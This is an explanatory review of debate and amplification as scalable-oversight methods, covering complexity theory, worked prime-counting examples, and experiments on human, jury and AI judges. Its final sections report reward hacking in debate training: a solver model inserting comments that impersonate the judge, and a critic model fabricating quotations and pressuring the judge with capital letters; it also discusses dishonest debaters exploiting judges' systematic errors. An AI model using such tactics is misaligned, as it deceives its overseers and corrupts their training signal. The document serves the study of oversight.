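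Most of the improvement over random pixels came from making both debaters name a digit at the start. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and can wait to see which one the revealed pixels suggest. If the honest debater rules out a 6, the liar can start suggesting an 8. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0 per cent of these games, hardly better than with random pixels. With commitment, the honest debater had to refute only one lie, and the figure rose to 83.8 per cent. Reducing the judge's options from ten to two doesn't alone explain the gain, because the search programs played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar got credit if any of them worked.

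Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The obvious way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow this. So even near-perfect players can fail to convince the judge of the truth if the rules exclude the relevant evidence. The experiment also leaves out much of what makes human debate difficult, since the pixels are always genuine and the judge has no opinions about the subject. Later researchers tried debate with human judges and with language models.

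### How little the judge has to read

The PSPACE argument allows a debate to be very long, provided its length is polynomial. That would be a problem if a person had to read it all. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must inspect, across the question and the debate, to always reach the right verdict.

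They found that this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Doubling the length therefore adds a fixed number of bits.

The proof uses circuits, which are calculations built from simple parts called gates. Each gate takes in two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose the judge wants to know what a large circuit outputs for a certain input. Alice claims the output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate where he thinks she has made an error. The judge reads the gate's number and looks up three bits, the gate's two inputs and its output. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he named the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there, which contradicts her claim.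 Otherwise Alice wins.

A circuit with two gates shows why Bob can catch Alice in a lie. The input is 1, 0, 1. The first gate is an OR of the first two bits, which gives 1. The second is an AND of that result and the third bit, which also gives 1. Bob correctly says the output is 1 and Alice says it is 0, so she has to write down a wrong value for at least one gate. If she writes 0 for the first gate, Bob points there, because 1 OR 0 is 1. If she writes 1 for the first gate and 0 for the second, Bob points to the second, because 1 AND 1 is 1. In a circuit of any size, a false final output requires at least one gate value that doesn't follow from that gate's inputs. When Alice is right and writes down the true values, Bob has no error to point to.

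Naming one gate in a circuit of s gates takes log₂(s) bits, so the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits in total. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this from circuits to whole debates by applying the same method to the judge. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The judge's rule for deciding the debate runs in polynomial time, so a circuit of polynomial size can compute it. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made, and Bob points to one step. The judge checks that step and doesn't have to read the whole debate.

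They say around 20 queries are enough for a question a million bits long. That figure is a little low, because the logarithm of a million is about 20 and the theorem allows a constant multiple of it. If the judge's rule needs a circuit with n² gates, where n is the length of the question, the formula gives 43 bits, and for n³ gates it gives 63. These numbers are still tiny, and they couldn't be much smaller. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one in light of the last, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log₂(n) bits.

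An older result seems to beat this limit, but it rests on different assumptions. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to follow a debate between two candidates. They proved that the voter can pick the winner with high probability by reading a few randomly chosen bits of the debate, and that the number of bits stays the same however long the question is. That number doesn't include what the voter reads of the question itself. The voter also relies on chance and can be wrong, while the 2026 judge makes no random choices and is never wrong. Finally, the candidates have to write in a special code that makes cheating show up throughout the transcript.

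The debate itself can still be long. Alice may have to write out a trillion values so that the judge can look at three of them. The proof also gives both debaters unlimited computing power and requires everyone to know the judge's rule as an exact circuit. Nobody can write down a person's judgement in that form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human values and judges that are themselves opaque language models among the open problems. For a human judge, the result is best read as encouragement that the amount of reading need not make debate impractical.

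### What the judge has to be able to do

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI, where Irving now works, lists good human input among the things debate needs to solve outer alignment. The 2018 paper was already fairly specific about what good input would involve.

The judge must be able to decide the last and smallest point in dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma on page 1,729. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about "functors" and "adjoints". The judge doesn't know these words, but may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. Because Alice claimed that this lemma contained the first mistake, she can't then move on to a different one. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about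 this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. Much expert reasoning also depends on concepts that nobody can apply so mechanically, where the example helps less.

Judges must also be willing to give up prior beliefs. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters know are true but the judge rejects. Since the debate follows only one path, Bob may not get to argue for those premises. Psychologists use the term belief bias for judging an argument by what one already believes instead of by its logic. Possible remedies include a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. Skilled debaters will also try to reduce or exploit the bias, which helps only if reducing it is easier than exploiting it.

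Some questions have no answer that a short debate can establish, so the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. Bob can defeat this claim only by naming an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Judges who accept such admissions too easily will teach the models to say that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if that happened all the time. They would find it harder to notice the opposite failure, where a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent couldn't convince the judge of that.

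Finally, the judge has to treat one exposed flaw as decisive. If Alice ignores nine of Bob's points and refutes the tenth, she should win, because otherwise the debate would have to cover every branch of the tree. In competitive debating, she would lose marks for leaving the other nine unanswered. The rule may feel wrong to a judge who found one of those nine points moving, and it is also awkward when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, none of them essential. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

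Li and colleagues give a case where the strict rule works well even though no single flaw would overturn the conclusion. Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question support a certain view, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the view, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of exposing a false entry, in which case Alice loses the debate. Ten independent attempts would catch the lie about 95 per cent of the time. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single false entry could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. Li and colleagues' protocol therefore lets Bob win if he can show that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on a few pieces of evidence.

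## How are debate and amplification related?

Amplification and debate both divide a hard question into a tree of smaller ones. Amplification combines answers from every branch, while a debate follows one branch down to a point the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting prime numbers. A small version of that problem, counting the primes up to 16, shows how each method would work. The correct answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

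### Counting primes both ways

In amplification, H asks one copy of X how many primes there are from 1 to 8, and another how many from 9 to 16. The copies answer 4 and 2, and H adds them. Each range splits in half again, down to single numbers, which H can check alone. The full tree has 31 nodes, 16 for single numbers and 15 for additions. X learns single numbers first, then pairs, then fours, and H does only one addition for each training example.

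Now suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are 7. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 7. The true total is 6, so at least one of her counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half too.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
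| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has checked four sums and one number. For the primes up to 2²⁰ (about a million), the tree would have about two million nodes, but the debate would need only 20 halvings.

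Bob can steer the debate to 15 only because he knows the true counts. If he guessed which half to dispute each time, he would reach 15 one time in 16. The judge also has to accept Alice's claim that there are 4 primes up to 8, because Bob didn't dispute it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, finds this a strange thing to ask of a judge. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), he points out that the judge must take claims about huge calculations as true until someone refutes them, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. He would prefer the judge to assess each claim on its merits, though his argument for debate would then cover only problems in NP, not all of PSPACE.

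The circuit method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues puts the whole tree into the debate. Alice would write out all 31 counts at once, and Bob would name either a count that is wrong for a single number or one that doesn't equal the sum of the two counts below it. The judge would still look only at that place.

### Why both reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues observe that debate and amplification match two different definitions of PSPACE. Debate matches the definition based on games between two opponents that last a polynomial number of moves. Amplification matches the one based on recursion to a polynomial depth, where a calculation calls on smaller copies of itself.

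The prime example shows why these are equivalent. A computer can count the primes among 2ⁿ numbers by going through the tree one branch at a time. It stores only a partial total for each of the n levels, so it needs little memory, though it takes a very long time. A debate about the same count ends after halving the range n times. More generally, a computer can use recursion to find who wins a game, by working out who would win after each possible move. Conversely, two players can turn a recursion into a game by having one state the result of each part and the other pick a part to dispute.

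This analysis assumes perfect play in debate and, in amplification, that X copies the amplified answers perfectly at every level. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as any in NP), let alone the hardest problems in PSPACE, so theories of oversight should start from what models can learn. On that view, we can learn little from the shared limit about which method would train the better model.

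### Translating one method into the other

To compare the methods in practice, Irving and colleagues split amplification into three parts. The Answerer is X. The Questioner and the Checker together do the work of H', with the Questioner choosing sub-questions and the Checker combining the replies.

| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Answerer, which imitates the amplified answer | A debater, which learns to win |
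| Choose what to examine next | Questioner, which imitates people's sub-questions | The opposing debater, which also learns to win |
| Give the human verdict | Checker, which composes an answer from the replies | Judge, who compares the debaters' claims |

Only the middle row differs much. In amplification, a Questioner asks what a person would have asked, while in debate, an opposing debater looks for whatever will expose flaws in the other side's case. Debate therefore has two strong models and one human or stand-in for a human, whereas amplification has one strong model and two stand-ins.

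The training signal also differs, since a debater learns from the result of a whole game and X learns from each step. Irving and colleagues think developers could adjust the signal in either method. Demski suggests giving a debater 1 point for an apparently decisive reply and taking away 2 when the opponent's next reply defeats it. He later conceded that he had little argument for preferring this to a zero-sum game.

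Christiano and colleagues think the largest conceptual difference is in who answers the sub-questions. In amplification, an independent copy of X with no stake in the main question answers each one, while in debate the answer comes from a debater who is defending a position. For example, when Alice says how many primes there are from 13 to 16, she has already committed herself to a total.

Adding cross-examination to debate narrows this gap. Barnes told Filan that developers can save a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate and question it later. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't tailor its story to the latest dispute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that cross-examination raises debate's theoretical limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential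 time to check. The theoretical match between amplification and debate therefore applies to debate's simplest form, without cross-examination.

### Who finds the right question

In a comment on Demski's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, distinguished two versions of the claim that people can solve problems by breaking them into pieces. In the strong version, a person can either answer any given question directly or find sub-questions whose answers settle it. In the weak version, a suitable tree of sub-questions only has to exist, and a person shown any part of it can check that part. Amplification needs the strong version because people choose the sub-questions. Debate needs only the weak version, provided the debaters are good enough to find the tree.

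This matters most when there are very many possible sub-questions. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, a debate needs only two moves if the judge can compare any two places. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 destinations. Debate doesn't always save this much. Finding one better destination refutes Alice, but no single prime refutes a wrong count, so the debate about primes still needs one more halving each time the range doubles. Irving and colleagues say the same of averages over large datasets.

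Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written many critiques of alignment proposals, gave the example of designing a secure cipher, which involves trying to break each candidate. In amplification by imitation, H would seemingly have to know how to divide up the work of breaking ciphers, whereas a judge only has to recognise a successful attack. Christiano disagreed that H would need to be an expert, because H could ask several copies of X for solutions, add a random attempt, and keep the best. But he added that this amounts to trial-and-error training inside the tree and has the same dangers.

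Christiano thinks debate is better than amplification at finding errors. An error deep in the amplification tree may never come up in training, while a debater trained to win has an incentive to steer towards it. This was already his main argument for debate in 2015. An opponent might have helped in the gardening transcripts, where splitting the task obscured the assistant's suspicious behaviour. A second model rewarded for exposing deception would have had an incentive to point out that behaviour, if it noticed the deception.

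### Where one human error does harm

If H believes that 9 is prime, X learns this in amplification. X then learns counts of primes that are one too high for 9–10, 9–12, 9–16, 1–16 and every larger range that includes them. Nobody further up the tree has a reason to check 9 again.

In a debate that ends at 15, the same belief that 9 is prime does no harm because 9 never comes up. But a debater who knows about the belief can steer the debate to 9. If Alice honestly says there are 6 primes, Bob can dispute 9–16, then 9–12, then 9–10, and finally 9, where the judge sides with him. Over many such games Alice will learn to answer 7, unless she can correct the judge by replying that 9 is 3 × 3. A judge's error is therefore most dangerous in debate when it is predictable and hard to correct in a few words.

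In both methods, random errors are less serious than fixed beliefs. Irving and colleagues note that a model trained on examples can average out random errors. But in the permutation experiment, Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy still fell slightly from each level of the tree to the next, because a right answer depends on several right answers below it.

The PSPACE analysis leaves out human error, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes it in the mathematics. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim in each round and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone still has to measure those rates for each use.

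### Which one to prefer

The main argument for amplification is that, when it works by imitation, it doesn't reward persuasiveness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) attributes its safety to the fact that everything the stronger model can do comes from human supervision. Hubinger adds that a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one, perhaps because it offers fewer points to attack. He also thinks we have no way of knowing what perfect debate would look like, unlike with HCH.

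Irving and Christiano are less willing to rely on this difference. Christiano expects amplification to need some training by reward in the long run, because a model that can't imitate an expert exactly may lose whatever made the expert's behaviour good. Once H rewards the answers that look best, a model trained by amplification can also get more reward by being persuasive. Barnes thought that if persuasive falsehoods are a problem, debate will certainly have that problem and amplification might.

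Debate is also much easier to try out with people. Barnes pointed out that a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 participants if no participant is to see the whole problem, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. Debate's faults are therefore easier to find, which might make it look worse than a method few people have tested.

Many objections apply to both methods because both rely on breaking a question into a tree of smaller ones. Yudkowsky suspected that nobody can divide the invention of Hessian-free optimisation into steps that make sense to a person. If he is right, H can't assemble the answer and a judge can't follow the argument for it. If people are bad at weighing several pieces of weak evidence, H will combine the replies badly and the judge will misjudge a debater's summary of them. Poor sub-questions, however, are mainly a problem for amplification, and a gap between the two debaters'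 abilities is a problem only for debate.

### Combining them

Irving and colleagues propose a change to each method that brings it closer to the other. Developers could train amplification's Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, which would also remove debate's advantage on the holiday question. Or they could train debaters to imitate human-written statements as well as to win. Demski suggests another combination, in which the judge can use debaters from the previous round of training to hold smaller debates that help decide the main one.

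Hubinger proposed a fuller hybrid in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). Each debater is a person with access to the model, so the debate takes place between amplified models. Developers train the model both to match the amplified answer and to win the debate. After each argument, the amplified model also decides whether the answer is good enough to stop. If the debate always stops after the first argument, the procedure is pure amplification, and the more arguments follow, the closer the procedure comes to ordinary debate. Developers could also reduce the weight on winning over time, so that training ends with imitation of the amplified answers.

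A commenter objected that people in the middle of the game may not play to win, which could change the best strategy for the model advising them. In the commenter's example, the model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The model should then recommend paper half the time, so that the person actually plays it a third of the time. A model trained this way would learn to correct for its user's habits, and might no longer recommend the moves it would make itself. Hubinger was not very worried, because he wanted the process to end as amplification anyway and expected the model to become about as good as the person and model together.

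### Only what people can check

All of these combinations still depend on Shah's weak version. For the methods to reach an answer, there must be a tree in which a person can verify every answer at the bottom and each higher answer given the ones below it. The person must also never approve a wrong answer when the answers below it are right. A better Questioner or a stronger debater can find such a tree only if one exists.

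Demski gives a reason to hope that one usually exists, at least for rejecting bad plans. He argues that if a plan violates our values, someone should be able to explain to us how, because otherwise it is unclear what makes them our values. He extends this to arguments, assuming that someone can explain what is wrong with any bad argument. He doesn't regard the assumption as clearly true.

Barnes gave Filan an example of knowledge that fits this pattern badly. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the training data and seemed reasonable beforehand. If an opponent challenges the rule, the model can't defend it with a short chain of reasoning. The judge would have to go back through the data to check the rule.

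## How reliable are judges in practice?

The theory of debate assumes that the judge can tell which side has won. In 2018, Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could do this, because of belief bias, and left the question to experiments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell asked researchers who study human judgement to help run them. Since then, people have judged debates about short stories and science, and AI models have judged debates about maths and computer code. In the newest studies, researchers also use the verdicts to train the debaters.

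### Debates about a hidden story

Many early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and co-authors showed judges one- or two-turn debates between people, but this did not make the judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Julian Michael and co-authors used the same kind of question and found that debate helped judges.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described experiments in which two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. One debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Both debaters can show the judge verified quotes from the story. The experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. Consultancy stands in for ordinary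 reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the rater also hears only one side.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate beat consultancy in the 2023 study, but only with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4. The 2022 debates had been very short. The hidden story probably mattered too, since a judge who can't see the text depends on the debaters for every fact. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage on these questions shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from debaters finding the right sentence for the judge, which is useful but easier than exposing a bad argument.

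*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden story but used AI debaters. The strongest debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and people outperformed AI judges in every format. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when a Google DeepMind team ran debates without the hidden text in 2024, debate no longer reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

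### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues returned to the original worry about prior beliefs in five experiments with 507 people in total. The experiments covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.

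Each participant chose between two more specific statements. In one case the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and the participant chose again. The debaters had no private text to quote from. The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA and did not ask experts to check them.

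The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, where judges heard only one adviser. It went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, yet these judges became more confident.

The debate percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 at the start and 53 at the end. This is a real improvement, but the judges started below chance. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the final score is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

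Another group watched a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as the judges who answered about the debated statement. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that corrections carry over to related questions. They may be right, but this score was not significantly above chance either.

### What a training signal needs

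Nobody has established how accurate a judge must be for training to work. Training favours honesty when honesty earns a debater more reward than lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes scoring oversight methods by how much they favour truth-telling over deception. If the honest debater wins 57.6 per cent of the time and the liar wins 42.4 per cent, honesty is ahead by about 15 percentage points.

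Whether 15 points is enough depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose each judge has a 57.6 per cent chance of being right about every claim, and the judges' errors are independent. A majority vote of about 115 judges would then be right 95 per cent of the time. Training would push the model towards the truth in the same way, though slowly and at great expense if the judges are people.

Now suppose judges are right 80 per cent of the time on 60 claims out of 100, and only 24 per cent of the time on the other 40. Their average is still 57.6 per cent, but on those 40 claims a debater wins more often by defending the falsehood. A widely shared false belief, like the one about 9 in the prime-counting debate, would produce this pattern. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues had roughly one judge for each of its 100 pairs of statements, too few to tell the two cases apart.

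A trained debater would also look for the 40 bad claims. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and call urgently for solutions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results show how judges perform on average, not at their worst.

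*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sketches a debate protocol that would tolerate some of these errors even if nobody knows where they are, provided that the judge is wrong on only a small fraction of questions. An error rate of two in five would be too high. But this condition applies to the smaller questions the judge answers during a debate, which ought to be easier than ruling on the whole debate. The experiment to run would therefore measure how often people get those smaller questions wrong.

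### Juries

Voudouris and co-authors also suggested that a jury with varied members might be harder to exploit than one judge. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. With a majority vote, people's accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When more confident judges were given more weight, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for people in any of the experiments. These percentages are for group decisions and fit a total of 72 groups, so weighting by confidence gave only two more correct decisions after the debate than a majority vote.

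In one experiment, small groups of people read a debate and then discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

Confidence might be more useful as a filter, because developers could train only on the verdicts judges were confident in. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3 per cent of individual verdicts were right after the debate. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0 per cent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased this to 75.0 per cent, but kept only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts. However, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, so a debater in training might learn to raise judges' confidence without improving their accuracy.

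When all the members of an AI jury were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, juries of seven did no better than juries of three, and requiring the members to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In three-member juries, members in the minority gave in to the majority 25.8 per cent of the time when they were right and 17.7 per cent of the time when they were wrong. With different models on the jury, this pattern was reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

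The varied panels also had different personas written into their instructions, so the choice of models may not fully explain their better results. Still, it makes sense that identical judges failed, because voting cancels errors only when the judges make different ones, and seven copies of a model make mostly the same errors. A company that builds a panel from its own models is likely to have the same problem.

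### AI models as judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so most training with debate will probably use an AI judge. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. The table shows how often each model chose the true statement when the researchers had not assigned it a belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
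| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models already got most of the facts right, so a debate could add little. Gemma, which has only four billion parameters, ended up no more accurate than chance.

To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers then instructed some of the judges to hold the false general belief. Debate sometimes helped these judges and sometimes made them worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to give that viewpoint up if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept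 its false belief may have been keeping to its role rather than failing to follow the argument.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when debate will help. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program can check. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic, a second copy of that model, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. Neither version required a model to argue for an answer it considered false, which makes the comparison fairer than one in which half the consultants must lie.

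The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
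| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

A simpler prompt halved the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. A second consultant arguing for an answer did not have this effect on the programming problems.

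In those three pairs the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own. In the other two it was no better, so it couldn't help the judge. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone isn't enough to make it a useful critic.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues read samples of the verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, when it otherwise tended to summarise the two sides' arguments. Judges in the successful pairs kept checking nearly every time.

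Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In both failures the critic lacked an advantage and the judge stopped checking, so we can't tell from the study which mattered more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update from June, adds a maths task and gives a simpler condition: debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. That would fit Gemma's collapse, but it is a problem for a method meant to let weak judges supervise strong models, because the weakest judges seem to benefit least.

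In these experiments, judges did about as well after a single critique as after a full debate, which suggests that a developer who only wants to label answers could skip the rebuttals.

### Letting the advisers change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, attribute debate's poor results with weak judges to competition between the debaters. In their alternative, two advisers who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then reconsiders and may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then decides.

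The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both far weaker than the advisers.

| What the judge had to go on | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

With debate, these judges chose between the two answers about as accurately as a coin toss. They did worse than when the advisers made their cases without replying to each other, so the replies seem to have lowered accuracy. With stronger judges, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three to four points, much as expected from Elasky and colleagues' threshold.

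But the weak judge contributed very little to the winning method. GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Believing the stronger adviser in each pair would have given 64.6 per cent, slightly more than the discussion achieved. The method therefore depends on advisers who want to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They add that debate is equally vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. In theory, though, rewarding a model for winning debates should lead it to expose a dishonest opponent. Jiang and colleagues didn't train their debaters, so their comparison doesn't test this.

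### Training on the judge's verdicts

A debater rewarded by a judge will gradually learn what sways that judge. In 2023, an early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on the questions about stories, with debaters assigned answers to defend.

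Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked whether debate also produces a better model. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice, who solves a competition-style maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers froze the judge, so it could not learn. It gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

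The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained Alice alone with the same judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In a second comparison, they trained her on the correct answers to see how good she could get with a perfect training signal.

| Training signal | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
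| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer key. This is a gain of two percentage points, based on three runs without Bob and four with him. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate how certain the gain is.

Bob's effect after the peak is more impressive. Without him, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to insert comments in which she impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues tracked this reward hacking by measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts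 and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The correlation fell steadily without Bob, but with him it remained stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

On a task with no answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful to them than one that reaches the same accuracy only briefly.

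Two other ways of helping the judge did worse than giving it no help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, and making Alice write her work in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy.

Alice learned to fool the judge sooner when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals didn't help, but their debaters weren't being trained, so they weren't learning to fool the judges.

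Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction by mentioning what she was supposed to do. With training, she soon learned to ignore it, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They note that this is a mild test, since a model told to misbehave is much less likely to keep doing so than one that has learned to.

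### Critics that fool the judge

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but while he often conceded that a solution was right early in training, he rarely did later. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them as real.

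Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that Bob need not be honest, because only Alice's first answer matters once training is over. Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as he can, like a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. But the post also reports that Bob fell short of this ideal, writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw.

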